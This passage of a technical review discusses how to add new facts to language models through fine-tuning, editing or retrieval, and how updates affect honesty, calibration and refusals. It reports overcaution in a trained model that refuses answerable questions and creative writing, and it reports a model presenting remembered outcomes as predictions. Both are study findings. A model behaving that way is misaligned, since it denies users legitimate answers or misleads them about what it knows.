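| "I don't know" | Early stopping | 36.3 | 22.4 | 41.3 |
| The true answer | 50 epochs | 38.8 | 61.2 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | 50 epochs | 34.4 | 21.2 | 44.4 |

The new labels removed about 35 false answers but also 7 correct ones. Scoring that only counts correct answers would therefore still rank the model trained on them lower. If a correct answer earned one point, that model would rank higher once the penalty for each false answer exceeded about a fifth of a point.

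Longer training did little harm to the relabelled model. Its accuracy on the questions it answered stayed at 61.8%. It lost about two correct answers per 100 questions, and these seem to have become refusals rather than false answers. Some of this protection must come from leaving out the new facts, as in the earlier runs without the Unknown pairs.

The relabelled model was also somewhat too cautious. It refused 41 of every 100 test questions, but only a third of the questions were Unknown, so at least 8 of those 41 refusals were about facts it had some knowledge of.

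Kang and colleagues suggest why such labels affect answers to questions outside the training set. Pretraining has already linked a familiar question to its answer, and fine-tuning strengthens that link. When a question is unfamiliar and has no such link, the model can still lower its loss by learning what answers to unfamiliar questions usually look like. It then follows that pattern when answering other unfamiliar questions.

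They tested this first with multiple-choice questions. When the correct option was B or C for every unfamiliar training question, the model shifted towards answering B or C on unfamiliar test questions, but still tended to answer familiar ones correctly.

Kang and colleagues then trained three models on trivia. As the test questions became less familiar, the model trained on the true answer to every question gave more false answers, while the model trained to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions declined more often. For the third model, they placed the same number of "I don't know" labels at random, and it declined about as often on familiar questions as on unfamiliar ones. The benefit therefore depends on putting the labels on questions that the model being trained can't answer. Labels made for a different model would be partly random for this one.

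### Teaching the fact or teaching the admission

A single training example can teach a model a fact or teach it to admit that it doesn't know that fact, but not both. For the question "Who runs Calder Instruments?", the answer "David Osei" teaches the fact, while "I don't know" teaches the admission. When Gekhman and colleagues replaced answers with "I don't know", the resulting model was more honest, but it had no chance to learn the facts they had removed.

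Kang and colleagues' account suggests a further problem. Every new fact is unfamiliar to the model before training, so five hundred pairs that name the new heads of obscure companies would also teach it to answer questions about obscure companies by confidently giving a name. Adding five hundred unanswerable questions with the answer "I don't know" should help, but if the model can't tell the two groups apart at first, its fallback for unfamiliar questions may become a mixture of names and refusals.

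One way round this is to teach the model the facts before teaching it to admit ignorance. Becker and colleagues mention work by Liu and colleagues (2025), who add the facts through continued pretraining before supervised fine-tuning. A developer could train on documents about Osei, test what the model has learned, and then write the question-and-answer data. By then the model would know about Osei but not about Pike's severance pay. The order matters because "I don't know" labels go out of date. "I don't know" was a correct answer to "Who succeeded Joan Pike?" in January but is wrong from March.

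### Keeping training answers within what the model knows

Most replies in fine-tuning data are longer than a single name, and one reply may mix claims the model knows with claims it doesn't. Becker and colleagues compared four ways of limiting such replies to what the base model already knows, an approach they call *knowledge-aligned* fine-tuning.

| Method | Who writes the training answer | Which claims count as known |
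|---|---|---|
| FLAME | The base model, for questions that need facts | Everything the base model writes |
| UNIT | The original author, with some claims cut | Claims to which the base model gives a high enough probability |
| Evidence Rewrite | The base model, for questions that need facts | Claims it wrote that Wikipedia supports |
| Recall Rewrite | The original author, with some claims cut | Claims the base model recalls consistently |

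The last two are new. Recall Rewrite, the more successful, works as follows:

1. A stronger model, GPT-5-mini, splits the original answer into separate claims and picks out those that need factual knowledge.
2. It writes five differently worded questions about each of these claims.
3. The base model answers each question twice.
4. GPT-5-mini judges whether each answer supports or contradicts the claim. The claim counts as known if at least two of the five questions produce a supporting answer and no more than two produce a contradicting one.
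5. GPT-5-mini rewrites the original answer without the unknown claims. If too little remains, it writes a refusal.

The base model was Qwen3-4B, and the training data were 3,468 questions and answers that volunteers had written for the Open Assistant project. About 79% of the claims that needed factual knowledge counted as known. Becker and colleagues then asked each fine-tuned model for biographies of 500 people and had other models check every claim against the person's Wikipedia page. The counts of unsupported claims below are approximate and calculated from the published figures.

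| Training | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Share supported | Refusals | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 5,061 | 9,000 | 36.0% | 4 | 34.1 |
| FLAME | 5,066 | 9,800 | 34.0% | 6 | 33.4 |
| UNIT | 5,043 | 6,100 | 45.1% | 3 | 43.1 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 3,663 | 5,000 | 42.3% | 6 | 39.9 |
| Recall Rewrite | 2,561 | 2,000 | 56.2% | 252 | 76.4 |

Recall Rewrite removed about 7,000 unsupported claims, but it also removed half of the supported ones, and the model refused to write about half of the people. UNIT is better for anyone who needs coverage, since it removed nearly 3,000 unsupported claims and only 18 supported ones. FLAME didn't help, perhaps because training on a base model's own text reinforces the errors in that text.

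The FActScore column greatly exaggerates the gain. This score is the average, over all 500 replies, of the share of claims that the evidence supports, and it treats a refusal as fully supported. A model that refused every time would score 100. For Recall Rewrite, 252 of the 500 replies contribute a perfect score without containing a single claim. Taking them out gives an average of about 52% for the biographies the model did write:

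$$\frac{500 \times 76.4 - 252 \times 100}{248} \approx 52.4.$$

The same correction barely changes the figure for ordinary fine-tuning, which is about 34%, so the improvement among written biographies is closer to 19 points than to 42.

Some of those 19 points may reflect easier subjects, because Recall Rewrite's model skipped many obscure people. Both models made about ten supported claims per biography they wrote, while unsupported claims fell from about 18 to 8. Comparing only the people both models wrote about would show how much the writing itself improved. Still, the refusals were well placed, since Becker and colleagues found that almost all of them were for people the ordinary model had made things up about.

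#### Fewer refusals from the same refusal examples

In the study's most informative experiment, Becker and colleagues held the refusals in the training data constant. They built three training sets with the same prompts, each with 1,777 ordinary answers and 302 refusals, and varied only the share of known claims in the ordinary answers.

| Known claims in the ordinary answers | Biographies refused (of 500) | Share of claims supported |
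|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% |

All three models had the same number of refusals in their training data, but those trained on unknown claims almost never refused. Interference between similar names doesn't obviously explain this, so the result makes Gao and Schulman's habit explanation considerably more credible for abstention. However, the result comes from one small model, and the answers also differed in length, averaging 16.5 claims in the first set and 12.6 in the last.

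It also suggests that adding refusals to an update may not be enough if the rest of the data go beyond what the model knows. Training on data that were half known and half unknown to the model was nearly as bad as training on data that were all unknown.

#### Refusing questions it could answer

UnknownBench, which mixes answerable and unanswerable questions, shows the downside of the extra caution. The rates below for answerable questions follow from the published precision and recall.

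| Part of the test | Unanswerable, declined: ordinary | Unanswerable, declined: Recall Rewrite | Answerable, declined: ordinary | Answerable, declined: Recall Rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False premises | 56.6% | 64.1% | 12% | 23% |
| Invented concepts | 43.9% | 66.3% | 12% | 27% |
| Real questions with a noun swapped for an invented one | 50.7% | 79.1% | 24% | 47% |

On the last part, the model trained with Recall Rewrite declined 28 percentage points more of the unanswerable questions and 23 points more of the answerable ones. Much of this change is general reluctance to answer, and the model became only a little better at telling the two kinds of question apart. It also refused some tasks that need few facts. In a test of instruction following, it refused 30 of 541 prompts, and most of those 30 were requests for creative writing.

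Knowledge-aligned training also can't add new facts by itself. Recall Rewrite would delete David Osei from any answer that mentioned him, because the base model can't recall him. If the model has already learned about him from documents, probing it again should lead Recall Rewrite to keep him in the answers. The developer would have to repeat the probing after each update, which takes a lot of computation because every claim requires ten answers from the base model and several judgments from a stronger one.

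### Does confidence follow a change in knowledge?

A model can express degrees of confidence instead of only answering or refusing. After an update, its confidence should rise for a fact it has just learned and fall for one it has just lost. Wang and colleagues call this property *persistent calibration* in *Evaluating Persistent Calibration Under Evolving Model Knowledge*. A method of estimating confidence has this property if its estimates keep matching what the model knows as that knowledge changes, without new training each time.

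Wang and colleagues used checkpoints, the copies that developers save at intervals during pretraining, as successive versions of a model. Two checkpoints get mostly the same questions right, so an ordinary test can completely miss a failure to update confidence scores as the model's knowledge changes. When the researchers reused an early checkpoint's confidence scores unchanged for later ones, the AUC was still above 0.8.

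Their remedy is the *knowledge contrast set*, which contains only questions that one checkpoint answers correctly and the other incorrectly. A score that reflects only a question's obscurity is the same for both checkpoints, so it can't favour the correct answer over the wrong one. On the contrast set, the reused scores had an AUC of exactly 0.5.

The table shows results for Marin 8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, on questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. *Self-consistency* adds up the probability the model gives to its answer over different wordings. The trained methods use LoRA to teach the model to state its confidence from 0 to 9. The last column gives the share of contrast-set questions on which the correct answer had the higher confidence, with gained and lost facts weighted equally.

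| Method | AUC, all questions | AUC, contrast set | Higher confidence in the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always trust the later checkpoint | 0.549 | 0.735 | 50% |
| Trained on earlier checkpoints | 0.834 | 0.759 | 70% |
| Self-consistency | 0.886 | 0.760 | 67% |
| Trained on the later checkpoints themselves | 0.890 | 0.825 | 73% |

Self-consistency scores almost as well as training on the later checkpoints across all questions (0.886 against 0.890), but much worse on the contrast set (0.760 against 0.825). Even that 0.760 is only slightly better than always trusting the newest checkpoint, which scores 0.735 (first row) because later checkpoints are usually better. When gained and lost facts count equally, that advantage disappears, and self-consistency is right about two times in three.

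Wang and colleagues suggest that many different confidence signals work equally well on one version of a model, but only some of them track its knowledge. They trained an add-on that estimated confidence well at one checkpoint, with no loss in performance there, but was generally useless at the next. Good calibration before an update therefore does not guarantee good calibration after it. Training on several checkpoints at once usually helped. For Marin 8B on TriviaQA, it raised the contrast-set AUC of the method trained on earlier checkpoints from 0.642 to 0.806, though it made almost no difference for Olmo 3 7B.

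These checkpoints are far apart in pretraining, and an update that adds a few hundred facts changes the model much less. The effect may also depend on the method used to add the facts. Wang and colleagues cite Hasegawa and colleagues (2025), who found that knowledge editing leaves models underconfident, as measured by token probabilities. This is hard to reconcile with the near-certainty ROME gives to an edited statement, unless the model loses confidence mostly in other answers. A developer can build a contrast set for any method by asking the same questions before and after the update and keeping those whose answers changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong.

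### Confidence in the model's own answers

How a tester asks a model for its confidence can distort the result. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) studied six open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on MMLU. Post-training raised the average calibration error by 13 percentage points, and the chat format added nearly 3 more.

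They then showed each model a question with a proposed answer and asked how confident it was that the answer was correct. The answer appeared either as the model's own earlier reply or as something the user supplied. The models were more confident in an identically worded answer when it appeared as their own. The average difference was 16 points when the researchers read confidence from the probability of "true", 18 points when the model gave a percentage, and 27 points when it chose a phrase such as "somewhat high".

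The remedy, which needs no training, is to copy the model's answer into a user message before asking how confident it is. This cut the average calibration error by 10 to 26 points, depending on how the model expressed its confidence. Some of that gain comes from the test design. The models had to rate all four options for each question, three of which were wrong, so anything that lowered confidence in every option would have reduced the error. The remedy makes the model's confidence more realistic, but it may not help the model tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

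Developers seldom publish enough for outsiders to check a model's calibration. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) reviewed the reports for nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them.

### Knowing the cutoff and the date

A model that could identify when its training data ended could at least decline questions about later events, and models do this to some extent. *TiEBe* (2025), a test about notable world events, found that most models refused more often on events from 2023 to 2025, around and after their cutoffs. But one of them, Sabiá-3, also refused unusually often on events from well before its cutoff. *LLMLagBench* (2025) describes models that invent events from long after their real cutoff, even though the cutoff date they give is too early.

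In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured what models know and what they claim to know about the same facts. Their 2,226 questions cover US economic statistics, share prices and interest-rate decisions from 1999 to 2026. One question asks for the inflation rate in June 2023 and offers four values. A second version of the question lists each value twice, once with a claim to know it and once with an admission of guessing. When measuring knowledge, they left out numerical questions that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's figure.

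GPT-5 chose the right value from four options 76% of the time but claimed to know only 38% of the facts. Even when it said it didn't know, it was right 61% of the time, while chance would give about 27%. The gap between accuracy and claimed knowledge was widest for share prices, at 59% against 5%. Recognising a number among four options is easier than producing it, so the model may have been correct in some of these cases that it couldn't recall the value unaided.

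GPT-5 recognised where its knowledge ended in time much better than Llama 3.3 70B did. GPT-5's accuracy and its claims of knowledge both dropped after the third quarter of 2024, in line with its published cutoff of September 2024, and it disclaimed essentially every later fact. Llama's accuracy fell to chance after mid-2021, but it went on claiming knowledge for seven more quarters, until early 2023. A user who relied on its published cutoff of December 2023 would have trusted it for even longer.

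When Qian and colleagues told GPT-5 to assume it was the month before each event, its claims to know the outcome fell from 39% to 1%. But its accuracy only fell from 76% to 75%, and it presented remembered outcomes as predictions.

A model's estimate of the current date is no more reliable. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that the year a model gives as the current one comes from its supervised fine-tuning data. When they shifted every year in those data by a fixed amount, the model's answer shifted too, even as far as 2223. The year implied by a model's verb tenses comes from pretraining. In 13 base models, this implied year was within a year of the training cutoff on average, and fine-tuning on the shifted data moved it to the target year in only one of eight cases. Weight editing could change either year, but not both together.

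An update can therefore leave the two inconsistent with the new facts. Suppose a developer trains an assistant on documents from March and then repairs its chat behaviour with replies from the original model. The assistant might correctly name Osei as chief executive and still give last year as the current year, because the replies reflect the older date. No single cutoff would describe this model, because its new training would cover one company's appointment in March and nothing else from that month. Qian and colleagues' procedure finds the point where accuracy drops, so it would place the cutoff in December and miss what the model had learned about Calder.

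## Choosing a route and testing the update before release

A developer can teach a model that David Osei now runs Calder Instruments by training it on question-and-answer pairs or documents, editing its weights, or letting it look up the press release. Only a few studies have compared several of these routes on the same new facts, and they mostly measured accuracy. Any ranking of the routes by honesty therefore has to draw on separate experiments that used different models and questions.

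### Routes tested on the same facts

*Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (Ovadia, Brief and colleagues, 2023), an early comparison, tested three models with about 7 billion weights on 910 questions about events after their training data ended. Retrieval beat continued pretraining, though training on several paraphrases of the same text helped.

Abonizio and colleagues found a smaller gap between retrieval and training after they trained Llama-2-7B-chat on many varied rewrites of their news articles. The original model did only slightly better than the trained one when a keyword search added an article to its prompt. Retrieval lost much of its lead when the search returned five short chunks instead of a whole article, so the result depends on how well each route is built.

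Retrieval also lowered accuracy on unrelated questions. When Abonizio and colleagues placed retrieved news before questions from seven general tests, accuracy fell more than it did after all but one of the training methods. The weights hadn't changed, so the irrelevant text must have caused the drop. A system that adds text only when a question needs it should avoid most of this drop.

In *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) used four-option questions that require combining several facts about events of 2024. Guessing would score 25%.

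| Model | No update | Continued pretraining | Retrieval | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 27.6% | 32.0% | 65.4% | 81.3% |
| Llama2-7B | 27.8% | 32.9% | 67.2% | 83.2% |
| Llama2-7B-Instruct | 32.6% | 39.2% | 75.3% | 88.4% |

Supervised fine-tuning has a large lead here, but the two methods weren't tested on equal terms. The fine-tuned models had an added classifier to pick one of the options, and they were trained on questions written from the same passages as the test questions. The retrieval system had only three worked examples. Supervised fine-tuning also scored higher on an older science test whose facts the models may already have learned, so training on the format probably explains part of its lead.

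In *RING*, Xu, Pang and colleagues (2026) tried to build the search into the model's weights. They copied the model's feed-forward layers, trained the copy on new documents, and added a router that chooses between the original and the copy at each token. The model then learned to write out a relevant passage from memory before answering. Reinforcement learning rewarded it for passages that matched the source and for correct answers.

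The test used about 170,000 news documents from June and July 2025 and 10,000 questions, in English and Chinese. The table gives percentage accuracy for Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion weights.

| Method | 8B, English | 8B, Chinese | 14B, English | 14B, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 6.8 | 7.2 | 7.3 | 7.7 |
| LoRA | 21.4 | 22.1 | 22.7 | 26.4 |
| Training all weights | 26.9 | 27.1 | 28.8 | 31.8 |
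| RING | 35.1 | 32.4 | 41.2 | 37.9 |
| Retrieval, best single passage | 33.8 | 35.3 | 31.8 | 33.3 |
| Retrieval, ten passages re-ranked to three | 39.5 | 41.1 | 38.3 | 39.8 |

The strongest retrieval pipeline beats RING in three of the four comparisons, although the paper's abstract describes RING as matching or surpassing retrieval. RING's clearer advantage is speed. In English, the 8-billion-weight model starts replying in 0.4 seconds, compared with about 4 seconds for that pipeline.

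RING also creates a risk to honesty. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the passage the model writes from memory may paraphrase or distort the original. If it is labelled as retrieved text, a user would reasonably take it for a quotation, so the model could present invented evidence as well as invented answers.

*Assessment of RAG and Fine-Tuning for Industrial Question-Answering-Applications* (Sturm, Pichlmeier and colleagues, 2026) compared retrieval with fine-tuning on BMW's car manuals and internal quality reports. In tests of two GPT-4o models and two Llama 3 models, retrieval consistently beat fine-tuning. With retrieval, the larger Llama model also performed as well as GPT-4o on the manuals.

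### What is known about honesty

None of these comparisons separates false answers from refusals in its main results. Yang, Song and colleagues always made the model choose an option, and Sturm and colleagues left out questions that the documents couldn't answer. So the table below relies mainly on the experiments described in earlier sections.

| Route | Confabulation | Overconfidence | Inconsistent beliefs | Correcting a mistake | Strength of evidence |
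|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs | Replaces some known answers with false ones | Not measured for new facts | Often fails on rewordings and implications | Needs more training | Strong for lost answers, weak for abstention |
| Fine-tuning with self-distillation | Loses far fewer known answers; abstention not measured | Not measured | Good on indirect questions in one study; replaced facts little tested | Needs more training | Moderate, mostly from small models |
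| Continued pretraining | Some false claims in summaries; abstention not measured | Not measured for updates to full-sized models | May learn a fact in only one direction | Needs more training | Moderate for learning, weak for honesty |
| Synthetic documents | Fewer refusals about the taught events; other questions not measured | Calibration not measured; the model may defend a false fact | Few for plausible facts, more for implausible ones | Hard, because the model may argue for the error | Moderate, mostly from false facts |
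| Knowledge editing | Adds false details and disturbs related facts | Near-certainty in the edited statement; reports of underconfidence elsewhere | Common | Needs another edit, which can damage earlier ones | Strong for inconsistency, weak for calibration |
| Retrieval | Incomplete text can prompt false answers | Worse calibration in several models | The old answer can return when the search fails | Replace or withdraw the document | Strong for accuracy, moderate for honesty |

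Retrieval's clearest advantage is in correcting mistakes. It isn't clearly better at preventing confabulation, because a model can invent an answer when a retrieved page is incomplete, just as it can when its training is incomplete. The evidence on overconfidence is the weakest, because for most routes nobody has compared a model's calibration before and after it learned a set of new facts.

### Commercial services and published guidance

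Companies that rent a model can often change its weights only through the developer's fine-tuning service. *FineTuneBench* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested the services of OpenAI and Google, varying the number of epochs and leaving other settings at their defaults. At the time, the examples in the two companies' documentation focused on output formats and structured replies, with no systematic tests of how well fine-tuning adds knowledge.

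The three OpenAI models learned to repeat nearly all the news answers they were trained on, but answered 56–98% of reworded questions correctly. Replacing old facts was harder. These models applied changed medical guidelines correctly in 30–54% of short patient cases, and used a renamed programming function correctly in 6–18% of coding tasks. The two Gemini models could barely repeat their training answers. These are 2024 models, and the services may have improved since.

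Wu and colleagues also tested whether a model would apply a new fact where it didn't belong. They taught it that the temperature at the first pitch at Dodger Stadium on 8 September 2024 was 103°F, then asked about the same date in 2030, and it answered 103 again. The five models correctly declined to answer only 2–10% of questions about future dates. There are no figures for the models before fine-tuning, and a prompt that required an answer of a few words may have discouraged them from declining.

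*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a general guide to building AI systems, recommends retrieval when knowledge changes often or answers need citations. It recommends fine-tuning for style, format and new reasoning skills, and treats the two as complementary. These recommendations agree with most of the accuracy results, but the guide's decision table doesn't cover confabulation or calibration.

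Developers may also measure their published error rates under conditions that differ from a customer's. For instance, Anthropic's counts for Claude Sonnet 5.5 are based on questions it answered without looking anything up. A customer whose product searches the web needs to count false answers and refusals separately with search on, since search can change both.

### Four cases

#### Prices or office-holders that change every week

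The evidence strongly favours retrieval here. Updating the weights weekly would mean 52 rounds of training or editing a year, and the damage from each round can accumulate. When Xu and colleagues trained all of a model's weights on successive batches of news, accuracy fell from about 27% to 12% after 100,000 documents. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) describes a live-events assistant that uses retrieval for similar reasons. The assistant's catalogue can change without retraining, and its developers can check the search step separately from the model.

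The software should search for every such question, because a model often can't tell that its answer is out of date. It should also search a maintained, dated collection where one exists. Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026) tested this in *Asking For An Old Friend*, using German laws that had changed. Their system works out the date of the events in a question and retrieves only the version of the law in force on that date. On 115 questions about changes after the models' cutoffs, it scored 0.78–0.88, compared with 0.25–0.67 for open web search.

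The date filter also helps with older events. In one question, a police officer orders a blood test without a judge's approval in March 2017, but the law did not allow this until August of that year. A system that finds only the current law would wrongly answer that the order was lawful. The same kind of filter would let a model name Joan Pike when asked who was Calder's chief executive in January, and Osei when asked about March or later.

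A product that must work offline could instead keep a small document store on the device, updated whenever the device connects. If that is impossible, the safest course is to train the model either to decline questions about current prices or to give the date of its information with the answer.

#### A company's private documents

Retrieval is again the best starting point, given the BMW results and how easy it is to correct a file. It also lets the company control access, because a search system can leave out files that an employee isn't allowed to see. A model trained on those files might reveal their contents to anyone.

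Sturm and colleagues offer a way to compare costs. Let $G$ be the cost of generating an answer, $V$ the cost of checking it and $H$ the cost of finding it by hand. If $S$ is the share of correct answers and $R$ is the chance that a user tries again after a wrong one, the expected cost of a correct answer is

$$\frac{G+V+H(1-R)(1-S)}{1-R(1-S)}.$$

Suppose an answer costs $0.01 to generate, $0.10 to check and $1 to find by hand, and users retry half the time when an answer is wrong. A system that is right 80% of the time then costs about $0.23 per correct answer, and one that is right 40% of the time costs about $0.59. One unmodified model cost $1.43 per correct answer on BMW's quality reports, more than the $1 assumed for doing the work by hand.

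This formula assumes that users catch every wrong answer, so a confabulation counts as no worse than a refusal. A company should add a penalty for false answers that employees believe, which could change whether it chooses a bold or a cautious system.

Training is more attractive if employees often ask questions that draw on many documents at once, or if the search fails on unusual jargon. In the EntiGraph experiment, adding training to retrieval raised accuracy by only about two points. A company would have to weigh that gain against the damage document training can do to an assistant's other behaviour.

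#### One harmful error

Knowledge editing targets a single statement, such as a model's false claim that two medicines are safe to take together. But edited models often fail to give the corrected answer in free-form text, and some add false details to it.

A developer who controls the product can act faster by detecting questions about either medicine and placing a short, sourced correction in the prompt. Evidence on conflicts between retrieved text and stored knowledge suggests that current models will usually follow the correction. If the model still makes the error in testing, the software can block the claim and direct the user to a pharmacist. A refusal is acceptable here because the main aim is to stop the false answer.

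If other people can download the weights and run the model without these safeguards, the correction has to be in the weights. Training on varied documents, with a self-distillation penalty on unrelated questions, seems more promising than a single edit, though no study has compared them for this purpose. The documents should state the true interaction and avoid repeating the error, even to label it false.

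#### A whole new field

For a field with its own vocabulary and thousands of documents, the evidence favours continued pretraining on varied synthetic text, then using retrieval to answer questions. Training on the original documents alone is unlikely to be enough. It added only 4 to 7 percentage points in the experiments by Yang, Song and colleagues, while training on EntiGraph's expanded text came much closer to matching retrieval.

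A small pilot in *CRMA* (2026) suggests that training may help most with drawing inferences. On people's personal notes, retrieval was better for looking up facts, but a fine-tuned model with 1.1 billion weights was better at inference, even though the retrieval system used a much stronger model to read the notes. Wu and colleagues, however, found that none of their fine-tuned models got better at comparing two fictional people after learning facts about each. Fine-tuning's advantage may therefore depend on the material and on how the test defines an inference.

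Any training to decline questions should come last, once the model has learned the field. If the field changes monthly, or if each answer needs an exact citation, the developer should rely more on retrieval. If the material fits in the model's input, the developer could include all of it there and skip the training.

### Testing before and after the update

Whatever the route, the developer should fix the questions before the update and put them to both versions of the model with the same settings. For Calder, the test might look like this:

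| What to test | Example | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Old facts | Who founded another company the model knows well? | The answer stays correct |
| New fact | Who runs Calder Instruments? | The model names Osei, however the question is worded |
| Implications | Which company does Osei run? Who ran Calder in January? | The answers fit the new fact and its date |
| Near neighbours | Who runs a similar company? Who will run Calder in 2035? | Osei's name doesn't spread to other companies or dates |
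| Unanswerable questions about the same people | How much did Pike receive when she left? | The model declines |
| Confidence | How likely is each answer to be right? | Confidence rises for facts gained and falls for facts lost |
| Retrieved text | The same questions with current, outdated and false pages | The model follows the current page and rejects the others |

The old facts tested should include some that the model has learned only weakly, since the update damages these most. False answers and refusals should be counted separately throughout the test.

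Questions about the new fact should call for free writing as well as short replies. *EtCon* (2025) describes edited models that have stored a fact but fail to use it when they write at length. The tester should also sample each question many times, because an old answer can survive in a minority of replies. Hou and colleagues count a failure if the old fact appears in any of $k$ samples. If it appears in each reply with probability $p$, the chance of catching it is

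$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

An old answer that appears in 10% of replies has a 41% chance of appearing at least once in five samples and an 88% chance in twenty.

Near neighbours need their own test questions because a model can learn a fact too broadly. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) reports that a model trained on new knowledge occasionally applied it where it didn't belong. The Dodger Stadium answer shows the same problem with dates.

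The confidence test should include a knowledge contrast set, which contains the questions whose answers the update changed. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that earlier work on uncertainty mostly studied a model's current answers, rather than whether its judgement of what it can answer stays accurate after further training.

#### Testing with retrieved text

A model that will use retrieval needs to be tested with retrieved text, even if the update changed only its weights. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, made 1,000 edits to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then tested it on 174 facts that the edits didn't cover. For each fact, a passage either agreed with the model's original answer, gave a genuine update, made a false claim, or made a false claim and cited authority for it.

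A cautious form of LoRA left the model's MMLU score unchanged at 62.75%, but the model became much worse at judging which passages to accept. Among the quarter of decisions it was most confident about, the error rate rose from 21.7% to 34.2%. LoRA made the model less likely on average to accept a passage's claims, while MEMIT made it more likely to, so a test with only true updates or only false claims could make one of these methods look like an improvement.

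The edits also made the model's full answers less accurate. Anand gave the model one correct, one outdated and one deliberately misleading document for each question. Its accuracy was 59.2% before the edits, 47.1% after LoRA and 45.4% after MEMIT. Ordinary searches seldom return such a mixture, so these figures overstate the loss a typical user would see. A developer still has good reason to include conflicting documents in the test.

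Anand also found that AlphaEdit reduced the model's MMLU score to chance after 1,000 edits, though the edits still scored 100%. Park and colleagues had found only a small loss of general ability after the same number of AlphaEdit edits to a Llama 3 model. A developer therefore can't assume that a method's published results on one model will hold for another.

### How many questions to ask

Small tests can easily miss a real loss. Suppose accuracy on old facts falls from 93% to 91%, and the developer wants an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level. If the two runs are treated as independent, with accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$, each needs about

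$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2} \approx \frac{7.85 \times 0.147}{0.0004} \approx 2{,}900$$

questions. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% level and the 80% chance. With a few hundred questions, a two-point fall would usually look like noise.

Comparing the runs question by question normally requires fewer. Most answers will be right both times or wrong both times, and only the ones that change show whether the model has got worse. If $b$ is the share that go from right to wrong and $c$ the share that go from wrong to right, then

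$$n \approx \frac{7.85\,(b+c)}{(b-c)^2}.$$

Each row below describes the same two-point fall in accuracy.

| Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0% | 390 |
| 4% | 2% | 1,180 |
| 6% | 4% | 1,960 |
| 8% | 6% | 2,750 |

The developer can estimate how much of this change is random by running the old model on the test twice. If many answers differ between the two runs, the test needs more questions or less randomness in the sampling.

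Rewordings don't count as separate questions in this calculation, because a model that has forgotten a fact will tend to get most versions of the question about it wrong. If a test has ten versions of each of 300 questions, the developer should average the scores across each question's versions and treat the results as 300 observations, not 3,000.

Rare failures need a different calculation. If none of $n$ independent replies contains a harmful claim, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about $3/n$. So 300 clean replies suggest a rate below about 1%, and 3,000 suggest a rate below about 0.1%. These limits apply only to questions like the ones in the test.

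Testing many groups of questions also raises the chance that one will seem to get worse by luck. Sturm and colleagues used the Holm correction, which sets a stricter standard for each comparison when there are several. But a nonsignificant result doesn't show that an update is safe, because the test may have been too small to detect a decline.

A better approach is to decide in advance how large a loss is tolerable, then compare that limit with the whole range of plausible losses. If 4% of answers to 1,180 questions go from right to wrong and 2% go from wrong to right, accuracy falls by an estimated 2 points, with a 95% interval of about 0.6 to 3.4. A developer who can accept a fall of at most 2 points shouldn't release that update yet, because the true fall could plausibly be as large as 3.4 points.
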